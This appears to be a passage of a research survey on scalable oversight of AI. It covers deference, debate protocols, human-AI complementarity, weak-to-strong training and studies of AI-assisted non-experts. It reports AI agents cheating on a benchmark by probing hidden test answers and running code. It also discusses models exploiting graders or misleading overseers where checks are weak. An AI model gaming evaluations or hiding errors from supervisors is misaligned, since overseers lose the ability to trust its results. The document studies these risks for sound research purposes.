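The two sides may disagree partly because they have different subjects in mind. One defender of Cotra's proposal doubted that a model could invent a room-temperature superconductor that looks right to people but doesn't work, but thought the danger more serious in biology, and certainly in questions about society. Sometimes an answer that a judge can't assess can be checked later against what happened. In her post, Cotra suggests comparing a stock-picking model trained on the judgements of AI-assisted analysts with one trained on which shares actually rose over the following year. In the long run, she doesn't want to depend on outcomes, because a much more capable AI could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure them.

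### A match that comes from deference

Deference can lift a non-expert's score to an expert's level or above it. Suppose an AI and an unassisted expert each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, while a non-expert knows 30 of the answers and has no idea about the rest. If he defers to the AI on every question, he also scores 80, but he catches none of its 20 errors.

He can do better by answering the 30 questions he knows and deferring to the AI on the other 70. The AI gets 80% of those right, so his score is 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 86, which beats both the AI and the expert. This assumes the AI is equally accurate on the questions he knows and the ones he doesn't, so six of its 20 errors fall among the 30 he knows. He corrects those six and accepts the other 14. If the expert's mistakes are independent of the AI's, she correctly answers 16 of the 20 questions the AI gets wrong, without help.

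| | Score out of 100 | Right where the AI is wrong (20 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-expert alone | 30 | 6 |
| Non-expert who always defers | 80 | 0 |
| Non-expert who defers on what he doesn't know | 86 | 6 |
| Unassisted expert | 80 | 16 |

The non-expert scores 30 alone and 86 with the tool, and the unassisted expert scores 80, so the tool closes (86 − 30) / (80 − 30), or 112%, of the gap. The non-expert still catches only the errors he could have caught alone, even though by this measure the tool has more than replaced expertise. *Confirmation bias*, the 2025 paper on human judges, raises a similar worry about earlier oversight experiments.

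The general formula is short. If the person knows a share k of the answers and the AI's accuracy is a, then:

combined accuracy = k + (1 − k) × a

gain over the AI alone = k × (1 − a)

If the non-expert corrects 30% of the AI's errors (k = 30%) and the AI is right 80% of the time, accuracy rises by 6 points. If the AI is right 98% of the time, accuracy rises by only 0.6 points, to 98.6%. The non-expert's catch rate is still 30%, but it is now hard to measure, because the AI makes only 20 errors in 1,000 questions and the non-expert corrects six of them. A study would need a great many questions, or errors that the researchers had planted, to show whether the non-expert was doing anything useful.

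The independence assumption probably overstates how many errors a layperson will catch, because the questions he can answer tend to be easy for the AI too. If the AI gets 80 of 100 questions right overall but 95% of the 30 he knows, only 1.5 of its 20 errors are among those 30. He then scores 81.5 and catches 7.5% of the errors. The assumption can also understate how many errors a layperson will catch. The business owner knows things about her supplier that no AI has read, and if half the AI's answers were wrong on the 30 questions she knows, she would score 95 and catch 15 of the 20 errors. The worst case for oversight is an AI that has learned in training where its supervisor notices mistakes. All 20 errors might then be among the 70 questions he can't judge, and he would catch none.

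Proponents can reply that tools such as critique and debate are meant to reduce deference by letting the non-expert settle questions he couldn't settle alone. If a tool raises the number he can settle from 30 to 60, and the AI's errors are again spread evenly, he scores 60 + 0.8 × 40 = 92 and catches 12 of the 20 errors, six more than he could alone. Researchers can therefore distinguish real help from deference by comparing the share of the AI's errors that non-experts catch with and without the tool.

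If the questions are yes-or-no, a person who guesses whenever he doesn't know will be right by luck on about seven of the 14 questions where he can't see the AI's error. He would therefore get about 13 of the 20 right without the AI. With it he gets only six, because he copies the AI's answer where he would have guessed.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

Debate ought to help with these errors, since the opponent wins by exposing them. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a way it can fail, the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater splits an easy question into parts that are hard to judge. At least one part must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

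For example, two debaters might argue about whether a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is in fact the product of two 300-digit primes. A computer can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its divisors, so both debaters know that this one isn't. Alice claims that it is prime anyway. She argues that no number from 2 up to its square root divides it, splits that range into ten parts, and claims that none of them contains a divisor.

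Nine of Alice's ten claims are true. Bob knows that one is false, but he can't tell which without finding the divisor, and nobody knows how to do that in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer if the number is well chosen. Alice doesn't know where the divisor is either. Bob has to guess, and Alice splits the part he picks into ten again. After about 300 rounds, the judge tests a single number, which almost certainly doesn't divide the big one, so Alice wins. Bob could always find the wrong figure in the earlier example of counting primes only because the theory gave him unlimited computing power.

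If Bob showed the judge his quick test instead, the judge would have two long arguments, with no identified flaw in either, and would need some other reason to prefer Bob's.

A budget for a new school might add up 200 plausible estimates and still be far too low. A surveyor who knows what similar schools cost can see this, though she may not be able to name a line that is wrong. A non-expert judge sees 200 reasonable figures and a critic who can't fault any of them. The surveyor's sense that the total is too low comes from her experience, and the judge has no way to check it.

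Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that obfuscation also arose unintentionally in earlier debate experiments. One remedy, used in doubly-efficient debate, is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. For a large computer program, the debaters would have to document how and why every piece works, so they could no longer save work by going straight to the disputed point.

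Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead change who has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the question into parts as before. Bob, the estimator, only states the probability that each part is true. Alice must then choose a part where she thinks Bob's probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. If neither can find a flaw, Bob wins.

In the debate about the 600-digit number, Bob knows that one of Alice's ten claims is false, so he can give each a probability of 90%. Alice might say that 90% is too low for the third part of the range. Over many such numbers, she would be right about that part nine times in ten, which matches Bob's figure, so on average she gains nothing. The paper proves that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth, using not much more computation than she does.

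An honest Alice now has a harder job. Suppose her argument has 200 steps, all true and all necessary, and a dishonest Bob gives each a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all 200 hold is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so by Bob's figures her conclusion is probably false. Alice can prove any single step, but that only shows Bob was off by one percentage point, which is too small an error to win her the debate. If Bob had given each step 99.9%, the probability of her conclusion would have been about 82%.

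The protocol therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts must not greatly change the conclusion. Alice's 200-step argument does not meet this condition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a programmer who meets it by supplying many tests of her code. Bob may doubt that any single test proves much, but the tests together still make it likely that the code works.

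An honest prover can always win if she can find a stable way to split the question into parts that she can solve. If every workable split is unstable, the protocol rejects her argument even when it is correct, because it can't separate true unstable arguments from false ones. An honest estimator wins on average against a false argument whether or not it is stable. Without a stable split, the protocol therefore loses useful answers but doesn't accept false ones. The paper adds that people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend very precisely on many imprecise judgements anyway.

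This is a good tradeoff for safety, but it only partly answers the doubt about replacing expertise. Many sound arguments in law and mathematics fail if a single step fails, and an expert may be able to confirm one that a non-expert using this protocol would have to reject. The theory is also still being revised. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability using the probability of each part given the others. Three of the six authors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version uses the probability of each part on its own.

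### What the critics should expect to see

Critics should expect assisted non-experts to do no better where the AI is wrong than they would without it. They may still match or beat unassisted experts overall, but they should score only slightly higher than the AI alone, and that gap should shrink as the AI improves.

Experts who get the same tool should stay well ahead of non-experts. In the 100-question example, an expert who knows 80 answers and defers to the AI on the other 20 scores 80 + 0.8 × 20 = 96, while the assisted non-expert scores 86. The expert also catches 16 of the AI's errors, compared with six for the non-expert. Proponents expect the expert's lead to be small.

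The shortfall should be larger when people have to decide for themselves what to ask. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of business owners the same AI lawyer, and giving only one group a specialist's list of questions. The list would break the rules of a sandwiching experiment, but it would help show what causes the shortfall. If only the owners with the list wrote contracts as good as a specialist's, the missing skill would be knowing what to ask.

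Debates should help only when the honest debater can point to the flaw in the opponent's argument. Proponents predict that debates will favour the truth more as the debaters get stronger. Critics have reason to expect the opposite under the older rules, at least on some questions, because a stronger debater may also be better at building an argument whose flaw nobody can find.

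## The case for a different goal than matching experts

Some researchers think matching experts is the wrong goal. Developers need accurate judgements of an AI system's work, and it matters little whether one person could make them all. A non-expert who scores well below an expert may still be right on some items the AI gets wrong. A model may become more accurate than the flawed labels it learned from. A group of specialists may also be able to check work that none of them could check alone.

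### Choosing between two answers

Complementarity is the case in which human and AI judgements combined are more accurate than either alone. It can occur only if people and the AI make different mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI answer the same 100 questions separately:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Person wrong | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

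Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, call the share of items where the person is right and the AI is wrong the opportunity (here 10%). The risk is the share where the person is wrong and the AI is right (here 20%). A perfect chooser would pick the right answer whenever either of them had given it:

perfect chooser's accuracy = AI's accuracy + opportunity

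The perfect chooser therefore scores 90. If an expert scores 85 on the same questions, the perfect chooser beats her, though neither the person nor the AI does. The perfect chooser's lead over the better of the person and the AI is always the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

The opportunity is the share of the AI's errors that people catch, multiplied by the AI's error rate (50% × 20% in the example). It therefore shrinks as the AI improves, unless people catch a larger share of the remaining errors.

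A perfect chooser would have to know the right answers already. A practical one follows a rule, such as taking the person's answer whenever the AI's confidence is low. Suppose the AI is unsure about 20 of the 100 questions. It gets 10 of those right, while the person gets 14 right. The AI gets 70 of the other 80 right, so the rule scores 84 and gains four of the ten available points.

### Fact-checking at Google DeepMind

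In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried such a rule at Google DeepMind. They took 1,918 sentences from the replies of Google's chatbot Gemini to users. Three trained fact-checkers marked each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority verdict served as the correct answer.

The researchers then built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains how they bear on each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

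The human judges were 475 online workers whom the researchers had not chosen for fact-checking skill. About five of them rated each sentence. Their majority verdict was right 80.6% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using the people's verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or about 30 more correct verdicts than the AI gave alone.

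The next experiment tested whether the AI could help people judge the sentences that were hard for it, even though it judged them less accurately than people did. Separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of the AI's output. Individuals with no help were right 67.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, the only significant improvement among the nine kinds of help.

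The quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% without help to 79.3% where the AI's verdict, which these people did not see, was right. Where the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with the quotations and 61.5% without help, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better still where the AI was right (86%), but significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong. A bonus for accuracy did not stop them from following the AI's wrong verdicts.

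Jain and colleagues then collected more ratings from people who saw the quotations. The majority verdict was now right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%. The combination made over a quarter fewer errors than the AI alone (8.7% of sentences against 12.3%). But when people judged every sentence themselves, they stayed below the AI's accuracy even with help, so a study that tested only for a match would have counted this result as a failure.

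The gain might be smaller on new sentences, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. People from earlier rounds could take part again, so practice may explain some of the improvement. In a later round, unaided individuals were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first. Combining their verdicts with the AI's still gave 90.3%, but the quotations no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. The study also can't show whether the combination beats an expert, because the trained fact-checkers supplied the answer key.

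The main objection to complementarity is that someone has to identify the better source for each item without knowing the answer. A rule based on the AI's confidence can't catch its confident mistakes. By the percentages above, the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in sentences where its confidence was above 62%. The rule accepts all of those, whatever a person would have said. It would also do badly against an AI trying to mislead its overseers, which could appear confident by giving the same false verdict every time.

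Choosing between the two sources has also worked less well on wider sets of tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining them added only 0.4 points to the AI's accuracy. The best rules that Shi and colleagues tried averaged 0.3 points below the better single source.

### Learning from flawed labels

Weak-to-strong generalization means training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's labels in the hope that it performs better than those labels. With this method, the supervisor doesn't have to be right where the AI is wrong. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied it in 2023, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor. The procedure has three steps:

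1. Researchers train the small model on correct answers to a task and then have it label new examples. Some of its labels are wrong.
2. They train a larger model on those labels.
3. They train another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could have done.

The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

performance gap recovered = (large model with weak labels − small model) / (large model with correct answers − small model)

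If the small model scores 70, the large model trained on its labels scores 82, and the copy trained on correct answers scores 90, the large model has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60%. It would recover nothing if it reproduced all the small model's labels, including the mistakes. The formula resembles the one for the gap closed, but the top of the scale is now the best the large model can do, which may be above or below an expert's level.

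The method can work because the large model has already learned a lot from its initial training text, so the labels mainly have to indicate which task the developers want. Suppose a supervisor sorts film reviews into positive and negative and gets one in five wrong, with no pattern to the mistakes. The large model can already tell praise from complaint, and that distinction fits the labels better than anything else it could easily learn. It may therefore learn to sort reviews that way without reproducing the supervisor's mistakes.

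Burns and colleagues got this result on language tasks and chess, but not when they trained reward models, which is the use closest to RLHF. In some cases the large model also began to get less accurate late in training, as it learned to copy the supervisor's errors. The research group EleutherAI later repeated the procedure with a model 16 times the size of its supervisor. The larger model beat the supervisor on all 21 language datasets that left room for improvement. EleutherAI also tried several changes to the training, such as discarding suspicious labels, but none helped consistently.

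### Handing the search to AI agents

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for better methods. The task was to predict which of two chatbot replies is better, as a reward model must. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered at most 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days and recovered 97%, which cost about $18,000.

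Some of the agents' methods were simple. One recovered 68% of the gap by training the large model first on the half of the labels that the small model was most confident about, and then more gently on all of them. Another recovered 78% by estimating where the small model tended to be wrong and correcting the labels using the large model's initial predictions.

The methods did not always work in other settings. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried the label-correcting method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. They suspect they did a poor job of drawing out the model's own preferences,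 since they tried only one simple way of asking for them.

The agents also cheated. On the coding task, which was to judge whether a program was correct, they ran the programs and read off the answer. They worked out some of the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. But the agents could submit unlimited attempts, so even methods that didn't cheat could have overfit to the test questions.

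The 97% is therefore best read as a result about one pair of small models on one task. The agents could tell which methods worked only because the scoring server held the correct answers, which overseers of a system better than every expert would not have. Without such answers, developers would have to find a method on other tasks and trust that it carried over. EleutherAI similarly argues that even if a model generalises as its developers hoped, they need a check more reliable than ordinary human judgement to know that it has.

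A more basic objection concerns mistakes that follow a pattern. Suppose the supervisor labelling the film reviews marks every sarcastic review as positive. The large model can predict these labels better by learning that sarcasm counts as praise, so more training on them makes the problem worse. People often make mistakes of this kind. In the RLHF experiments described earlier, they approved wrong answers that looked right, and a strong model could learn from such approvals to produce whatever looks right to people. Human mistakes may also be easier than a small model's mistakes to predict for a model trained on a vast amount of human writing. If so, experiments with small models as supervisors make the method look better than it would be with people.

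### Combining better labels with better training

If the labels had fewer systematic errors, the strong model would have fewer bad patterns to learn. Ansh Radhakrishnan argued in a 2023 post that researchers should therefore treat weak-to-strong training and better supervision as a single field. In one example, a person reads an AI's critique of two of its own replies, chooses between them, and says how confident they are. The developers then train the reward model only on the confident choices. The critique is supposed to improve the labels, and leaving out the doubtful ones should make the remaining mistakes less harmful.

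The same post suggests training AI systems on difficult subjects where people can check the work well, and hoping that what the systems learn carries over to subjects where people can't. Designing secure cryptography, for example, may be as hard as alignment research but easier to judge. Neither idea deals with a model that deliberately behaves well only where it expects to be checked. Radhakrishnan did not see how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong methods would work on such a model.

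Another way to combine the approaches is to buy a few expensive labels and many cheap ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, set a notional price of $1 for a high-quality label and 10 cents for one from a small model. They trained a larger model first on the cheap labels and then on the good ones, and compared ways of dividing the budget:

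| Budget | Best use of the money |
|---|---|
| Up to $64 | Cheap labels only |
| $256 to $512 | Many cheap labels and some good ones |
| $1,024 or more | Good labels only |

With about $257 to spend on labels, the best mixture was nine cheap labels for every good one, and the model reached 77% accuracy. With about $4,100 spent entirely on good labels, it reached 87%. Larger models needed fewer good labels. Between 256 and 1,024 were enough to draw out most of the relevant knowledge in a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but were not reliably enough for a model with 8 billion. If this holds for human labels, larger models could need less expert time.

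In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use limited expert time to correct a small AI grader. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write plans for alignment experiments, and a copy of Haiku did most of the grading. Using only the copy's grades, they recovered 39% of the improvement that full expert grading would have produced. Further training made the plans worse while the grades kept rising.

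In the researchers' better method, the expert regularly writes comments on a fresh batch of plans, and the researchers retrain the grader on those comments. This recovered the whole improvement with a tenth of the usual number of expert gradings. For a different model that wrote short stories, it took about a third. The written comments mattered because the model learned much sooner to exploit a grader trained only on the expert's scores.

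The "expert" in these experiments was a stronger AI model, so they do not show how well the method would work with a human expert's comments. They also assume an expert who can judge the work reliably. The method can ease a shortage of experts, but it offers no way to supervise a system that is better than every expert.

### Specialists who can only rule answers out

For some problems, no single expert can judge the whole answer. For example, when a patient's illness could lie in the heart, lungs, gut or nervous system, a cardiologist may be certain that the heart isn't the cause without knowing what is. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such judgements.

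Each question has several possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The researchers pick one of these specialists at random and ask only whether the answer in that specialist's field is correct. A yes gives the researchers the correct answer, while a no rules out one option.

Suppose the AI has answered 300 four-option questions on which a specialist ruled something out, and in 20 cases the specialist ruled out the AI's own answer. If the specialists are reliable, they never rule out a right answer. When the AI is wrong, it has picked one of three wrong options, and because the specialist was chosen at random, there is a one-in-three chance that the specialist ruled out that option. The 20 cases therefore point to about 60 errors in 300 questions, or an accuracy of 80%. For K options, the formula is:

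accuracy = 1 − (K − 1) × share of questions on which the specialist ruled out the AI's answer

Each "no" carries less information than a full answer, so the method needs more of them. To get an equally precise estimate, the number of rule-outs for each ordinary label is:

1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

With four options and an AI that is right 80% of the time, it takes 350 rule-outs to match 100 ordinary labels. With 16 options and an AI that is right 20% of the time, it takes 7,100.

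In their experiments, Yin and colleagues generated the rule-outs from known answers instead of asking specialists. On summaries of medical papers sorted by type of disease, rule-outs alone gave an estimated accuracy of 68.8%, close to the 70.4% from ordinary labels. On a small set of Japanese company reports from 16 industries, ordinary labels gave 19.4%, while rule-outs gave 10.8% with a typical error of about 16 points, which is too imprecise to be useful. Combining both kinds of label, with more weight on the more precise one, made the estimates steadier. The researchers also used rule-outs to guide an automatic search for better ways of organising AI agents, and the resulting systems beat hand-designed ones on three benchmarks.

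Real specialists would make mistakes, and their fields overlap. If specialists wrongly said no to one in 20 of the cases that belonged to their field, the estimate in the four-option example would fall from 80% to about 76%. The method also needs a fixed list of possible answers. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open problems can be put in this form. For example, engineers responsible for different parts of a product can each confirm that a bug isn't in their part.

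The larger limitation is that this approach still depends on experts. They can use it to measure a system whose work spans more fields than any of them knows, but a non-expert can't replace the cardiologist. The method is also better at measuring accuracy than at catching errors. With four options, the specialists expose only about half of the AI's wrong answers, either by ruling out the AI's answer or by confirming a different one. In the other cases, they rule out an option the AI didn't choose, so its mistake stays hidden. If a problem is so hard that specialists can't confidently rule out the answer in their own field, the method gives no estimate.

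## Do assisted non-experts reach expert quality and speed?

AI tools often bring non-experts closer to unassisted experts, but few studies have found a full match. The clearest matches come from planning articles and from ultrasound scans in which software guides the operator or interprets the images. But members of the public who asked AI models about medical symptoms did no better than people who mostly searched the internet. There is much less evidence on speed, because most published results compare only quality.

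### Answering questions with an unreliable model

Bowman and colleagues ran their experiment in 2022 with a chat assistant that often made mistakes. People recruited through the data-labelling company Surge AI used it to answer multiple-choice questions from two tests, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY has questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the assistant to find the relevant passages.

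The tool did almost nothing to structure the work. Participants could ask the assistant whatever they liked, and they could restart the conversation if they suspected it had made something up. Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 alone. The percentages of correct answers were:

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Non-experts alone, majority vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
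| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, shown five solved examples | 61.9 | not tested |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Non-experts with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Non-experts with the model, majority vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (figures from earlier work) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The majority votes give more weight to confident participants. The best method for the model alone was to have it write out its reasoning 20 times and answer from the version that a scoring model rated highest.

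People working with the model beat its best score by about 10 points on both tests, and they beat their own unaided scores by more. Proponents of amplification predict this pattern. But the participants still fell well short of the expert figures. Individuals closed 55% of the gap on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. The expert figures describe groups, however, so the participants' majority votes are a fairer comparison, and those closed 50% of the gap on MMLU and 83% on QuALITY.

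The participants' notes suggest how they did better with the model than it did alone. They learned to trust its facts but not its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked about individual facts before asking for an answer, so that a wrong answer wouldn't sway them. Some asked whether each of the four options was true, each in a new conversation, to see if the model contradicted itself. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and looked it up in the text.

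These results are only a rough guide to whether non-experts can match experts, because no experts took part and each test's scores come from only four people. The researchers revealed the right answer after each question, which let participants learn what kind of questioning worked. Someone overseeing a system better than every expert would not get this feedback. Even with the feedback, the group was right only 81% of the time on the MMLU questions where its vote had the highest possible confidence, 99%. A later reanalysis examined how often people corrected the model and how often they agreed with it.

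### Data science with ChatGPT

In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues had specialists do the same tasks as the non-experts. The non-experts were consultants at the consulting firm BCG, most of whom had no coding experience. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to get ChatGPT, then running GPT-4, and 20 minutes of training in how to use it. The control group got 20 minutes of training in using Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and other public resources. Each consultant received two of three 90-minute tasks, which covered coding, statistics and prediction.

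BCG's data scientists designed the tasks with researchers at OpenAI so that ChatGPT couldn't solve them alone. A consultant who pasted in the task and copied the reply should therefore have done badly, so a good score is less likely to be the result of deference than it would be on a multiple-choice test.

Wiles and colleagues found that consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 percentage points higher than the control group in coding, 20 points higher in statistics and 17 points higher in prediction. But there was a statistically significant difference between their performance and that of data scientists who did the tasks without AI. The gains over the control group alone don't show how much of the gap between consultants and data scientists ChatGPT closed.

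The consultants' results also varied with their coding experience. With ChatGPT, those who could already code a little did as well as the data scientists on the coding and statistics tasks. In prediction, the assisted consultants remained well behind the data scientists. The consultants who could code may have differed in other ways too, but the result suggests that some knowledge of the field helps people use the tool well.

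Of the 986 consultants in the trial (the paper's abstract gives the sample as 573), only 487 submitted any work on the tasks. If weaker consultants were more likely to give up in one group than in the other, the real benefit of ChatGPT could be larger or smaller than the difference in scores.

After the tasks, the consultants answered technical questions without ChatGPT. Those who had used it earlier did no better than the control group, so they showed no sign of having learned any data science. Two 90-minute tasks leave little time to learn, though, and longer use might have a different effect. The consultants who had used ChatGPT were also worse than the control group at guessing which problems it could solve, and they overestimated it more. That is worrying for oversight, because a supervisor has to know when not to trust the system.

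### Outlines and articles at a financial firm

If a little knowledge of the field makes such a difference, people from neighbouring professions should get more out of an AI tool than complete outsiders. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested this at IG, a UK-based online trading firm. The experts were 12 web analysts who regularly wrote articles for the company's website. The other participants were 26 marketing specialists, who knew roughly what the writers did but had never written such articles, and 40 technology specialists, such as software developers and data scientists (group sizes from Rand, 2026, *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*).

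Everyone first planned an article, choosing its structure, keywords and main points, and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose who could use IG's own AI tools. IG executives graded the work from 1 to 5, and Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the average grades:

| | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
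| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

In *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), marketing and technology specialists with AI did better on outlines than writers without it. The tool closed 146% of the gap for the marketing specialists and 129% for the technology specialists. Giving the writers the same tool did not restore their lead, and the paper describes the assisted groups as statistically indistinguishable. These results are close to what proponents of assisted oversight predict, but the study included only 12 writers. If the researchers split them evenly, only six worked without AI. With so few writers, even a sizeable difference between the assisted groups could have gone undetected.

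On the articles themselves, the marketing specialists with AI almost matched the writers with AI, but the technology specialists with AI scored about half a point lower. According to Harvard Business Review, AI made almost no difference to the technology specialists, who scored 3.38 with it and 3.42 without it. Rand gives 3.42 as their score with AI, which leaves them behind by a similar amount. Neither source gives the writers' score without AI, so we can't compute how much of the gap the tool closed.

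Interviews with the participants help explain the difference. The marketing specialists could tell which parts of the AI's draft were good and improve the rest. Technology specialists often treated the article like technical documentation. Candelon and Bojinov report that these specialists cut the "marketing spin", removed the lines inviting readers to take the next step, and made articles too short to do well in search engines. One data scientist admitted that he hadn't really understood what the AI was doing and had "added random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

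Other technology specialists simply pasted in the AI's suggestions. None of the three published accounts gives a grade for the AI's unedited drafts, so we can't tell whether the technology specialists' changes made the articles worse. If an unedited draft would have earned 3.9, for example, the tool could write as well as the assisted experts, and the technology specialists were making its drafts worse. If it would have earned 3.4, the marketing specialists were adding something that the technology specialists couldn't.

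An outline is easier to judge because it follows a template, and a newcomer can see whether its keywords and headings make sense. Writing the article takes hundreds of small decisions about tone and emphasis, for which a newcomer has no template. The IG results therefore support a limited version of the claim that judging takes less skill than doing. The marketing specialists had never written such an article but could tell a good one from a bad one, while the technology specialists could neither write nor judge one.

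### Ultrasound scans by beginners

Some of the best evidence that non-experts with AI tools can match experts comes from medicine. An ultrasound scan normally requires a trained operator to move a probe over the body, find the right view and interpret the image. Several AI tools now do part of this work.

Baloescu, Bailitz and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Lung Ultrasound by Nonexperts*, tested a tool of this kind on 176 patients with shortness of breath. Each patient had two scans, one by a health worker using the AI and one by a lung ultrasound expert without it. Five expert readers, who did not know who had done each scan, decided whether the images were good enough for a diagnosis.

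The tool divides the chest into eight zones and takes the operator through them one at a time:

1. The screen shows roughly where to place the probe and what a good picture of that zone looks like.
2. As the operator moves the probe, the software labels the landmarks it recognises, such as the diaphragm or the shadows of the ribs. A meter shows how good the picture is.
3. When the picture is good enough and stays that way, the software records a clip by itself. It also looks for B-lines, bright streaks that can be a sign of fluid in the lungs, and records those when they appear.
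4. If the operator hasn't found a good view after 60 seconds, they can save the best clip so far.

The operator therefore never has to know whether a picture is good. The health workers' scans were good enough in 98.3% of cases, a difference of 1.7 percentage points from the experts (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 5.0). The difference wasn't statistically significant, according to the paper's abstract, which gives no margin fixed in advance. Still, whichever group was ahead, the interval rules out a shortfall of more than 5 points for the health workers.

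Four of the 21 operators in Baloescu et al. were physicians or lung ultrasound experts, and they did 38 of the 176 scans. The others were mostly nurses and medical assistants. Excluding the experts' scans hardly changes the result. Three scans failed, and even if non-physicians did all three, 135 of their 138 scans (97.8%) were good enough. The non-physicians also had some training, including two and a half hours of supervised practice with the software, so they knew more than a typical beginner.

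In the other main example, the tool also interprets the pictures. Doctors need to know how far along a pregnancy is, for instance to decide on treatment when a baby may come early. A sonographer estimates this by measuring the baby's head, abdomen and thigh bone. In a trial by Jeffrey Stringer and colleagues at the University of North Carolina and the University of Zambia, novices moved a cheap handheld probe across the woman's abdomen in 10-second sweeps. These are called blind sweeps because the novices did not have to find any particular view. The software estimated the age of the pregnancy from the videos.

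Contemporary OB/GYN's *How AI can improve antenatal estimation of gestational age* (2024) reports that the novices in the trial had one day of training and could not consult the sonographers, who scanned the same women with a high-specification machine. The researchers already knew each pregnancy's age from an early scan, which is more accurate. Among the 399 women with both estimates, the novices' tool was off by an average of 3.19 days and the sonographers by 3.03.

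The researchers had set an equivalence margin of 2 days, and Healio (2024) reports that the tool met their criteria. The margin was fairly generous, at about two-thirds of the sonographers' own average error. But the observed difference was only 0.16 days, so a much stricter margin might have produced the same result. The tool's estimate was within a week of the true age for 90.7% of the women, compared with 92.5% for the sonographers. The tool was off by more than a week for about 37 women and the sonographers for about 30, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

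Assisted non-experts may not match experts for every patient. The difference in average error grew to 0.70 days among women with a body mass index (BMI) of 30 or more, and the trial excluded twins, women with a BMI above 40 and pregnancies with known major abnormalities.

Other studies had similar results. The earlier *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment* found that the AI's estimates were no worse than the standard ones, even when novices used only two of the six types of sweep. AuntMinnie's *AI ultrasound model accurately estimates gestational age* reports a test in Chicago and Nairobi, with a stricter margin of one day, in which the AI's average error was 4.2 days, compared with 4.5 days for standard assessment. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* describes a larger comparison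 planned in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa, where trained sonographers and midwives using AI will scan 969 women.

The ultrasound results are good news for clinics without sonographers, but they are less useful as evidence about oversight. In the pregnancy trial, the novice holds the probe and the software makes the estimate. The novice doesn't have to judge whether the estimate is plausible, and so has no part in catching the roughly 37 estimates that are off by more than a week. In the lung trial, experts still judged the images afterwards.

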